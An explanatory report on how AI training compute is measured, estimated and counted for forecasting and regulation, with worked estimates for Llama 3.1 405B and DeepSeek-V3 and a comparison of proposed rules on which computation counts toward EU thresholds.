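# Measuring and monitoring AI compute for forecasting and governance

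## What AI compute is and why its measurement matters

AI compute is the computation used to train and run AI models, but the word "compute" has several senses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, applies it to chips together with the software and infrastructure around them. The report adds that others mean only the hardware, or the number of calculations a processor can perform each second. Researchers who study how a model was made usually mean the total number of calculations used to train it.

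Forecasters extrapolate compute figures to judge how fast AI will advance, and lawmakers use them to decide which developers a rule covers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes two such rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶. But the figures mostly come from outsiders' estimates or from the developers themselves.

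### Operations, speed and chips

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. A total in FLOP is an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, is a speed. Lennart Heim, who wrote the 2021 forum series *Transformative AI and Compute*, compares the amount of work to a distance, since the time needed to travel it depends on the vehicle.

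Heim and Koessler work through an example with Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At full speed, one A100 completes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week (604,800 seconds). At that rate, reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would take roughly 53,000 of these chips a week.

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. The most common kind is the GPU (graphics processing unit), which performs many calculations at once, while an ordinary processor performs only a few. Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) is more specialized than a GPU. According to USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide that a US commission on China wrote for Congress, this specialization can make it faster and more efficient for training and running models.

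A chip's speed also depends on the number format. A computer can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Fewer bits make the number less precise but let the chip process and move it faster. The A100's figure of 312 trillion operations per second applies to 16-bit numbers. A FLOP/s figure is therefore incomplete without its format, and totals in different formats cannot be compared directly.

A chip in real use does not reach the speed on its data sheet. The appendix to *Transformative AI and Compute* divides a computer into logic, which does the arithmetic; memory, which holds the numbers; and the interconnect, which carries numbers between them. When the interconnect is slow, the logic sits idle. Ten chips that each peak at 10 trillion FLOP/s deliver less than 100 trillion FLOP/s together because they spend time exchanging data. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a job achieves in useful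 operations, and anyone estimating compute from the number of chips has to assume a value for it.

### How compute becomes capability

A language model consists of parameters, numerical values that determine how it turns an input into an output. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training passes a very large number of tokens through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. A model with more parameters needs more arithmetic for each token, and a larger body of text contains more tokens, so training compute rises with both the number of parameters and the amount of text.

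Developers train AI models in stages. Pre-training, the large run on general data, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Post-training then refines the model, for instance through fine-tuning on examples from one subject or reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that inference for all users together generally takes many times as much compute as training.

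The evidence that more training compute gives a more capable model is largely empirical. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, between the compute used in pre-training and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. Heim and Koessler write that lower loss tends to go with greater capability. Heim also cites a historical argument from the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems and made short-term gains, but general methods that used more computation later outperformed those systems. The research institute Epoch AI reports on its *AI scaling* page that more compute, power and data have consistently brought better performance.

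Compute has never been the only source of AI progress. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, whose work Heim's series summarises, retrained newer systems to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found that the best of them needed 44 times less compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when a model is used. The size of the pre-training run accounts for less of what a model can do than it once did.

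### A run, a stock and its use

Measuring compute can mean measuring any of three things, and confusing them causes many problems. The first is the amount of compute used in a training run, or how many FLOP went into a particular model. The second is the stock of chips, or how much computing capacity a company, a country or the world has. The third is how those chips are used, or how an owner divides the chips' time among research, training, serving customers and other work.

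A training run's compute is a fixed total once the run ends, while a stock of chips is measured by its capacity to compute. Measuring that capacity requires more than counting chips, because their performance differs so much. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the quarter before, but that the shipment's computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. The roughly 800,000 chips shipped were equal to 2 million H100-equivalents, a unit that converts mixed hardware into a number of Nvidia H100 chips.

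A developer's stock of hardware limits the size of its training runs. Sastry and colleagues point out that a cluster's specifications show whether it could train a system of a given size, but not whether it did, because the same machines could have trained a dozen small models or run models for customers all year. Finding out how the machines were used requires a record of use. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes such a record for leading developers, divided into pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, inference inside the company and service to outsiders. If inference inside a company grows faster than service to customers, the company's AI systems may be taking over more of its research. The proposal rates the measurement as fairly feasible because companies probably track their compute closely to control costs, though sorting the uses into categories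 is harder.

Different people need different parts of this.

| Who needs the figure | A training run | A stock of chips | The use of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | The size of past runs, to find the trend | The limit on how large coming runs can be | The share that goes to research and not to customers |
| Regulator | Whether a model passes a legal threshold | Which companies could train such a model | Whether a developer has left out a run or a stage of training |
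| Export-control agency | Seldom needed | How many chips a buyer or country holds, and where | Who is really operating or renting them |
| Treaty inspector | Whether a declared run keeps to the limit | Total capacity, including undeclared sites | Whether declared work accounts for nearly all of the use |

The treaty inspector has the most demanding measurement task in the table. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a method called compute accounting, in which the inspector estimates all the AI compute a state has used at the sites in question and then checks how much of it the declared activities explain. If they explain nearly all of it, too little is left over for a large secret run at those sites. An export-control agency needs much less information, since a chip that has crossed the wrong border is a violation whatever it computes.

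### Measuring, monitoring and verifying

Household electricity use illustrates the difference between measurement, monitoring and verification. A householder who reads her electricity meter is measuring. If she reads it every month and notices a jump in consumption, she is monitoring. If she reports her readings to the supplier, and the supplier sends someone to check the meter, the supplier is verifying them.

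In the policy paper *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic define measuring as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as continuing to do so over time. Verification also involves another party who has reason to doubt the measurement.

China's national statistics on computing capacity combine the three. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), operators report every quarter, and officials convert the capacity of all processors, both AI chips and ordinary ones, into a single theoretical peak speed for 32-bit numbers. Random inspections cover at least a tenth of the machine rooms, and provincial authorities check electricity and traffic meters. The result is a verified figure for the stock of peak capacity, but it doesn't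 measure what the machines computed.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU's AI Act and the US executive order on AI (revoked in January 2025) both relied on developers' own figures for their training runs. According to the paper, neither had an independent technical way to check those figures or confirm that a developer had disclosed every relevant run.

### Where the claim came from

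Two works from 2021 are the main source of the idea that governments and forecasters need good compute figures before they can do much else.

Whittlestone and Clark argued that governments kept being surprised by AI. Governments had statistics on inflation and road traffic, but for AI they convened experts after something had already happened, which was slow. The paper proposes a permanent public capacity to measure AI. Most of its examples concern what deployed systems do, such as bias in facial recognition. It treats compute as one of several inputs to research, alongside data, talent and funding, which can sometimes give earlier warning than test results. If the computation behind a line of research rises steeply, officials can see which institutions are still able to take part. The paper suggests starting with small pilot projects and does not ask for privileged access to companies' internal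 information. Without that access, outsiders cannot see how a developer divides its compute between research and customers.

For *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series Heim described as exploratory, he and his collaborators assembled compute estimates for 57 AI systems. They found that the compute used in notable training runs had been doubling about every six months since 2012, a slower pace than OpenAI had reported in 2018. Heim warned that the numbers were mostly best guesses because most publications did not disclose the compute they had used. The third part of the series, *Compute governance and conclusions* (October 2021), argues that compute can be quantified in a way that data and algorithmic ideas cannot, which helps both analysts and regulators.

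Sound forecasts and enforceable rules both require accurate measurement of compute. Compute needs chips, buildings and electricity, all of which can be measured. Forecasts of AI progress use these measurements as inputs, as do laws and export controls, so any error in them carries over into both the forecasts and the rules.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the circulating estimate is half that. The model would appear to fall below the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, and a forecast that assumes compute doubles every six months would place the developer half a year further behind than it is. Some studies are exposed to both errors. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), for example, extrapolates training compute to predict how many models will exceed legal thresholds, and its median estimate is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. A regulator who hired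 staff based on that number would be relying on compute estimates both for the growth trend and for which models exceed the threshold.

Sastry and colleagues write that computing power can be easily measured, reported and verified. This is plausible for chips, which are physical objects with known specifications, but less so for training runs. They concede in a footnote that measures of training compute are not fully standardised, and a run leaves behind no object from which an outsider could determine how much compute it used. It is even harder to reconstruct how much a stock of chips was used over a year. Yet the best-known legal thresholds apply to training runs.

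Public data are also sparse. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) audited the public evidence behind forecasts and found only seven systems whose resource records could be matched to capability records. Compute figures were missing more often for some release dates and types of access than for others, so the gaps may well bias trend estimates as well as make them less precise. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for laws requiring reports to governments on capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, because otherwise a developer could train a dangerous model without any official knowing about it.

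There are three reasons to doubt the claim. First, compute may be a poor guide to risk even when measured well. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model from a modest training run may become much more capable when its user uses a lot of compute for inference. Second, rough figures may be enough. Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, acknowledge that there is no standard method for measuring training compute, but they consider the exact details "not critical" because the totals grow so fast. Third, governments could write rules for companies instead of models. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind, suggests this as a way to avoid disputes over what counts as training compute.

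## Estimating the compute of a training run

Developers and outside analysts calculate the compute of a training run in two main ways. They multiply the number of operations the model's design requires per token by the number of tokens, or they multiply the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and utilisation. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) stress that both methods only approximate the true total, because drivers, compilers and the chips' instruction sets all affect what the hardware executes.

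### Counting the operations

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters and adds up the products. Each parameter accounts for one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token for the forward pass, the computation from input to prediction.

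Training also needs a backward pass, in which the software works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, for a reason set out in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. For each layer, the software calculates how the prediction error depends on the layer's parameters. It also calculates how the error depends on the layer's input, because the layer before needs that result for its own calculation. Each of these takes about 2N FLOP across the whole model, which makes 4N for the backward pass and 6N for both passes together. Changing the parameters themselves adds very little, because the software does it only once for a large batch of tokens. If the developer trains on D tokens, the training compute C is therefore

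C ≈ 6ND

OpenAI trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter language model released in 2020, on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³ for the same run. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, still applies the formula to a table of open models. For Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

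Chips usually perform a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction. Some software counts this as one operation, but chip makers count it as two in their data sheets, and Epoch AI follows their convention. Mixing the two conventions makes an estimate wrong by a factor of two.

### Where the formula needs adjusting

In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the parameters sit in separate blocks called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts aren't used for that token, so N has to be the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Using all 671 billion in the formula would overstate its training compute by a factor of about 18.

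When texts are long, 6ND instead underestimates compute. Models use attention to relate each token to the other tokens in the text. Attention multiplies the tokens' numbers by each other, and 6ND misses these multiplications because they involve no parameters. The work they add per token grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation page for its database of AI models, gives the operations in an attention layer. Over the forward and backward passes, the part that depends on length comes to roughly 12 × layers × width × length FLOP per token, where width is the number of values that represent one token.

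Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report. Its parameters require 2,430 billion FLOP per training token. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, attention adds about 100 billion, or 4%. With sequences of 131,072 tokens, it adds about 1,625 billion, or 67%. These figures count only attention to earlier tokens, because the model doesn't attend to later ones. Counting attention to the whole sequence would double them.

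Meta trained mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens and used longer ones, up to 131,072, for about 5% of the data. With the halved figures, attention raises the total from 3.8 × 10²⁵ to about 4.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues get 4.06 × 10²⁵ in their own detailed count and conclude that the simple formula is sufficient in most cases. However, the *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts approximations only if together they change the total by less than 5%. Leaving out attention changes Llama's total by 6 or 7%.

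The error is larger for small models, because attention makes up more of their computation. The 2025 paper *Scaling with Collapse* lists 9.46 × 10²³ FLOP for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, while 6ND gives 7.2 × 10²³. Attention over the full sequence would account for most of the difference.

Assuming the wrong sequence length can cause a larger error than leaving attention out. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, with 32 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, the same table gives 1.29 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the 3.5 × 10²⁴ from 6ND. The difference is almost exactly what attention would add if Alibaba had trained on all 18 trillion tokens in sequences of 131,072 tokens. This is unlikely. Meta kept long sequences for the end of its run because the compute they require grows so steeply with length, and if Alibaba did the same, the true figure is much closer to the 6ND estimate.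 The two estimates fall on opposite sides of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

6ND can overestimate the training compute of a small model because it counts embedding parameters, which can be a large share of the total. The embedding is a table in which the model looks up each token, and the lookup needs no multiplication. Epoch AI gives the example of the original 2017 transformer, which has about 213 million parameters. A layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while 6ND gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, mainly because about 62 million of the parameters belong to embeddings. The effect is negligible in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

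D needs as much care as N because it counts every token the model processes, including repeats. Text used four times counts four times, so an estimate based only on the size of the dataset will be too low if the run repeats its data. The safest source for D is the training schedule. The original transformer's developers used batches of 25,000 tokens for 300,000 steps, so D was 7.5 billion tokens.

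In reinforcement learning, the number of operations depends on how many tokens the model generates as well as how many it learns from. The model generates answers, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the parameters. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or 2N FLOP, and learning from it takes the usual 6N, so the total is 8N per token if the developer uses every generated token once. The total for each token learned from rises if the developer discards many answers. Meta's post-training of Llama 3 included a related step, in which the model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers to a prompt and a second model selected among them. If one answer in ten is kept and all are equally long, generation takes 20N FLOP for every token kept. Applying 6ND to the kept answers would then omit about three-quarters of the operations.

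An estimate should also count the compute used by any other models that run during training. Erben and colleagues estimate the compute for one post-training stage of Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The stage compares the model's responses with those of a fixed reference copy, which adds a forward pass of 2N FLOP per token to the usual 6N. With 150 million tokens, the total is 8 × 150 million × 405 billion, or about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model. Parameters that the developer freezes during a later stage take less compute, at four operations per token instead of six.

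### Chips, time and utilisation

The hardware method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

C = chips × time × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Developers often report the number of chips multiplied by the training time, as chip-hours or chip-days. For ImageGPT, a 2020 image model, OpenAI reported roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. Epoch AI multiplied this by the V100's 16-bit peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, the 86,400 seconds in a day and an assumed utilisation of 0.3 to get 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

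The peak speed comes from the chip's data sheet, but the analyst has to pick the right figure. Nvidia's benchmarking notes for Llama 3.1 405B list the H100's peak as 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion for 8-bit numbers. Data sheets may also quote a higher speed that applies only when half the parameters are zero, in a pattern that lets the chip skip them. Using that figure for an ordinary run doubles the estimate.

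Utilisation is the hardest term in the formula to estimate. A company's records show how many chips it used and for how long, and the chips' peak speed is public, but utilisation depends on how well the developer has fitted a particular model to a particular cluster. Chips lose time waiting for data and for other calculations to finish. Newer chips still have to wait for data because memory speed has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed.

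Reported values for hardware utilization vary widely. Epoch AI cites about 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for LaMDA, a language model Google announced in 2021. It considers anything above 75% very unlikely, even on a single chip. Epoch AI now regards 30 to 50% as typical for large distributed runs, while Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60% for language models in general. An analyst who assumes 40% for a run that achieved 20% will report twice the true compute.

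A developer can measure utilisation, but the usual measurement relies on the counting method. Nvidia divides the operations that the model requires for a batch of tokens by the time taken, the number of chips and their peak speed. Multiplying chip-hours by this utilisation partly reverses the division, so the result will agree with the operation count unless the hours include idle time or the two counts treat attention differently. Such agreement is therefore weak evidence that either figure is right. Profilers, which are programs that record the operations in a run, measure more directly, but Epoch AI found that they can be very inaccurate and sometimes ignore operations they do not recognise.

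Utilisation also has two definitions. The forward pass produces intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them later. If the software repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform 8N operations per token instead of 6N. Model FLOP utilisation, or MFU, counts only the 6N that the model requires, while hardware FLOP utilisation counts all 8N. A run with an MFU of 40% would then have a hardware utilisation of about 53%, and using 53% in the formula would overstate the training compute by a third. The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving out the repeated operations, because they save memory but do not make the model more capable.

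In the forum's own description, the hardware method multiplies chip-days by peak speed, without adjusting for utilisation. This gives an upper limit, which is useful for showing that a run cannot have reached a given size, but it will usually be two or three times too high as an estimate of the compute used.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Few developers publish the inputs for both methods, but Meta did for the largest Llama model it released in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The formula yields 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Meta reports 3.8 × 10²⁵, which suggests that it used the same formula.

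For the hardware method, Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that reproduces Meta's model card, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. At their 16-bit peak, the chips could perform 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. Meta reports an MFU of 38 to 43%, depending on the number of chips and the sequence length. At 40%, the estimate is 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 16% more than the operation count.

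Attention probably explains half of this gap. Meta's published total excludes attention, but utilisation figures often include it. Nvidia, for example, counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens in this model, which is 9% more per token than the 6N estimate. Comparing the hardware estimate with the detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP narrows the gap to 8%.

Lost time could account for the rest, because chip-hours can include time spent on restarts, while utilisation describes only how fast the chips work while training is under way. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days. Of the 419 that were unexpected, about 78% came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Because all the chips work in step, one failed chip could force the whole job to restart. Even so, Meta says useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time.

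These numbers agree well. Meta measured 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip on 16,384 chips. At that speed, 30.84 million hours would deliver 4.44 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the detailed count is 91% of that. Some of the agreement may be luck, because the model card gives only total hours, without separating restarts or post-training from the main run. The 15.6 trillion tokens may also exclude the roughly 800 billion that Meta used for training on long sequences, in which case even the simple count rises by 5%.

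Meta's engineers trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens without discarding and recalculating intermediate results, so model and hardware utilisation should have been nearly the same for most of the run.

### DeepSeek-V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also contains both sets of inputs. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, 6ND gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek used 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, Nvidia's version of the H100 for the Chinese market, which has the same peak speed at these formats but slower links between chips. At their 16-bit peak, the chips could have performed 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. The operation count therefore implies a utilisation of about a third, which an outsider could work out even if DeepSeek had not reported it.

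However, DeepSeek performed much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high. Against that peak, the run's utilisation is only about a sixth. The effective utilisation lies somewhere between the two figures because the run mixed 8-bit arithmetic with more precise formats, but the amount of computation the chips did is the same whichever peak is used.

The choice of peak matters to someone who knows the chip-hours but not the model's design. Assuming 40% utilization, the 16-bit peak gives 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 20% above the operation count, while the 8-bit peak gives 7.9 × 10²⁴, more than twice the count.

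| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Operation count (6ND) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million (H100) | 2.79 million (H800) |
| Hardware estimate at 40% of the 16-bit peak | 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Utilisation implied by 6ND, 16-bit peak | 35% | 33% |
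| Utilisation implied by 6ND, 8-bit peak | Does not apply | 17% |

DeepSeek spent 2.664 million GPU-hours on pre-training, 119,000 on extending the length of text the model can handle and 5,000 on post-training. The 14.8 trillion tokens were used in pre-training alone, so the fairest comparison counts only the pre-training hours, which raises the implied 16-bit utilisation to 35%.

A fuller operation count raises it again. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper from the company, puts training compute at about 250 billion FLOP per token for sequences of 4,096 tokens, while 6N gives 222 billion. At that rate, pre-training took 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and ran at 39% of the GPUs' 16-bit peak. The count is 13% higher than 6N because it includes operations that 6N leaves out, which make up a larger share of the total when a model has relatively few active parameters.

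Both examples come from 2024 and consist almost entirely of pre-training. A run with a lot of reinforcement learning would be harder to estimate from chip-hours. Zhao and colleagues explain that when a model generates text token by token, memory speed quickly becomes the limit and the chips' arithmetic units are left waiting for data. Utilisation during generation is therefore probably well below 40%, and applying a pre-training figure to all the hours would overstate the total.

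### Which method to prefer

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation. The Frontier Model Forum also considers the operation count more precise. But Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators because it is simple, works with any training technique, and lets developers keep their designs and datasets secret. For example, AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, searched through many possible moves during training. Chip-hours include the time spent evaluating every position, so no one has to write a formula for the search.

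The choice of method depends largely on who is estimating. A developer knows exactly how many parameters and training tokens it is using and can calculate the total before the run begins. A regulator may find it easier to obtain chip-hours, which a cloud company could help confirm, but it cannot tell from them how many operations went to each technique. If a rule excludes certain kinds of computation from the total, the regulator will also need the operation count.

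According to Erben and colleagues, earlier work found that the two methods typically agree to within a factor of two, even when analysts had to guess some of the inputs. That is good agreement for two partly separate calculations, but the comparison covers only models whose developers had published enough information for both.

### Models whose developers disclose little

When a developer publishes neither the design nor the chip-hours, analysts have to piece the inputs together. Epoch AI looks for evidence on the number of chips and the length of the run, and fills gaps from comparable models. If nobody has reported the type of chip, analysts may be able to narrow it down from the developer and the year. Google, for instance, would normally use its own current-generation TPUs.

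An analyst can also estimate chip-hours by dividing a run's reported cost by the hourly price of a chip. This reverses the method in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which multiplies chip-hours by the hourly price to estimate what a run would cost on rented hardware. DeepSeek's stated cost of $5.576 million assumes $2 per H800-hour, so the division gives 2.788 million hours, the same figure DeepSeek published.

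Most cost figures are much harder to interpret. Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on public rental prices are about twice as high, on average, as estimates based on the hardware's depreciation during the run. For OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023), they estimated that depreciation and energy cost $40 million, while buying the hardware cost $800 million. A news report of GPT-4's cost could refer to either amount. It could also include staff, who accounted for 29 to 49% of total development cost in the four models that the team studied in detail.

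When information on hardware is scarce too, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its scores on benchmarks, or standard tests. For each of many benchmarks, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then uses these curves to find the compute that would normally produce the undisclosed model's scores, and combines the result with what it knows about the developer's hardware. To check the method, it leaves out some of the benchmark results and sees whether the estimates remain reasonable.

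This approach assumes that the undisclosed model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the models used to draw the curve. If the model was trained on better data or with a better method, it would score higher and the estimate of its compute would be too high. To limit this problem for leading models of 2024, Epoch AI compared them only with models at least roughly as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It also warns researchers to exclude these estimates when they study how benchmark scores depend on compute, because the estimates were made by assuming such a relationship.

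Each entry in the database carries a confidence grade, which stands for a 90% confidence interval.

| Grade | The true value should lie within | Typical evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | A factor of 3 either way | The developer reported the figure, or only utilisation is missing | A language-model run with known chip-hours and number format |
| Likely | A factor of 10 either way | An important detail is ambiguous | MedBERT, trained for a week on one V100 in an unknown number format, which could change the result fourfold |
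| Speculative | A factor of about 31 either way | Credible ranges for unreported hardware or training time | GPT-4, estimated from secondhand reports |

The staff set the intervals by judgement, based on which inputs they had to assume. The interval for the Confident grade looks wide compared with the differences between methods in the two worked examples, which were 16% and 20%. A single grade also covers training compute, parameters and dataset size, and reflects the least certain of them, so a compute figure may be more certain than its grade suggests.

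If an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is graded Speculative, the interval runs from about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶. This is too wide to establish whether the model exceeds the EU's 10²⁵ threshold or the 10²⁶ threshold in the former US order. A twofold difference between the counting and hardware methods hardly matters by comparison, because both would start from the same uncertain reports.

### The decline in disclosure

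Leading developers used to publish much more. The appendix to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists parameters, training tokens and FLOP for GPT-3, LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM, which were among the largest language models of 2020 to 2022. It also includes their smaller versions, down to a LaMDA with 2.1 million parameters. A reader can check nearly every row with 6ND. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens give 5.63 × 10²³ FLOP, which matches the table.

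By 2023 analysts were estimating GPT-4's training compute from secondhand reports. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that only DeepSeek, among companies that had recently released reasoning models, had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute allocation. They say that developers in general rarely report training compute, though they believe every major developer tracks it carefully.

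The number of models with a published estimate depends on how much uncertainty one accepts. Cottier and colleagues found 276 models from October 2015 to the end of 2023 with a training compute figure in Epoch AI's database, which then held 796 notable models from the field's whole history. Many of those figures are Epoch AI's estimates rather than disclosures. There is much less evidence for recent frontier models, and the 2026 audit of forecasting data could match records for only seven systems.

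Training compute is now easiest to estimate for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and count them. Many developers of these models also still state the number of training tokens, as the table in *UberWeb* shows for Qwen3 and several other models of 2025. The parameter and token counts are enough to estimate the number of operations in pre-training, but outsiders can't check that estimate against hardware use unless the developer also reports chip-hours. For closed models, outsiders often lack the parameter and token counts as well.

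## Deciding which computation counts

Someone must decide which activities to include before a formula for training compute can give a total. Before releasing a model, a developer may train a larger teacher model, generate training text, abandon a run that went wrong and test ideas on dozens of small models. Two analysts can agree on how much compute each of these activities used and still report very different totals, because one counts activities that the other leaves out.

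The text of the EU's AI Act leaves open whether a failed run or the training of a teacher model counts toward its compute threshold. The threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used for training. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, extends this to activities intended to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

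### Four sets of rules

Four documents from 2024 and 2025 propose rules for which computation to count, each for a different purpose. The Frontier Model Forum wrote its short issue brief for developers, and its rules exclude work that doesn't end up in the final model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier wrote *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) for policymakers in general. They want to count all the compute a developer uses on a project, so that nobody can make a model look small by moving work into an exempt category.

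For the EU's research centre, Erben and colleagues proposed counting a computation if it either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that are specific to the model and depend on its current state.

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out which compute developers should count under the EU AI Act. They should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with exceptions listed in the annex. The guidelines don't bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission's web page dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025 and listed no revision as of late August 2026.

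| Item | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts generated in reinforcement learning | No specific rule | Count | Count | Count under the general rule |
| Generating synthetic data | No specific rule | Counts, unless others released the data openly | Doesn't count if other models could reuse the data | Counts if the data is not public, including discarded output |
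| Larger model used as teacher | No specific rule | Training and running it count, unless it is an open model from others | Running it counts if its outputs guide the training directly; training it doesn't | Training it doesn't count |
| Reward model | No specific rule | Training and running it count | Running it counts; training it counts only if the two models improve each other | Training it doesn't count |
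| Fine-tuning by another company | No specific rule | The second company counts its own work, but not a free, open base model | Counts as an update to the final parameters | Counts, along with the training of the reused parameters |
| Failed or discarded runs | Don't count | Count | Don't count | Don't count if their only benefit was what people learned |
| Small experiments | Don't count if discarded | Count if they belong to the project; basic research is a grey area | Don't count | Don't count if their only benefit was what people learned |
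| Lower-precision operations | Count the same as others | No specific rule | Count the same as others | Count the same as others |

### Attempts, data and helper models

In reinforcement learning, generating attempts can take more compute than learning from them. The Go program AlphaGo Zero is an extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and about 10¹¹ FLOP to train on the result, so counting only the training would miss more than 99% of the computation. They include the search because its results depended on how well the program played at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different program.

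Synthetic data is text or other material that an AI model generates for training. Erben and colleagues recommend not counting the compute used to generate it when the data is reusable. They compare such data to human writing, which a developer can also use for any model. They also point out that an auditor would struggle to tell which parts of a dataset were generated by a model, let alone by which model. They concede that their recommendation is in tension with the recital, which names synthetic data generation.

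The European Commission follows the recital and counts the compute used to generate data that is not publicly accessible, including data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed them to find the 10. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. Casper and colleagues also exempt open resources, but would let regulators count those the same developer released recently, for instance within the previous six months.

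Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 with OpenAI's GPT-4o took about 25% of phi-4's pre-training compute budget, though it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. A developer that uses GPT-4o this way knows how many tokens it received, but not how many operations each one took, because OpenAI hasn't published the model's size.

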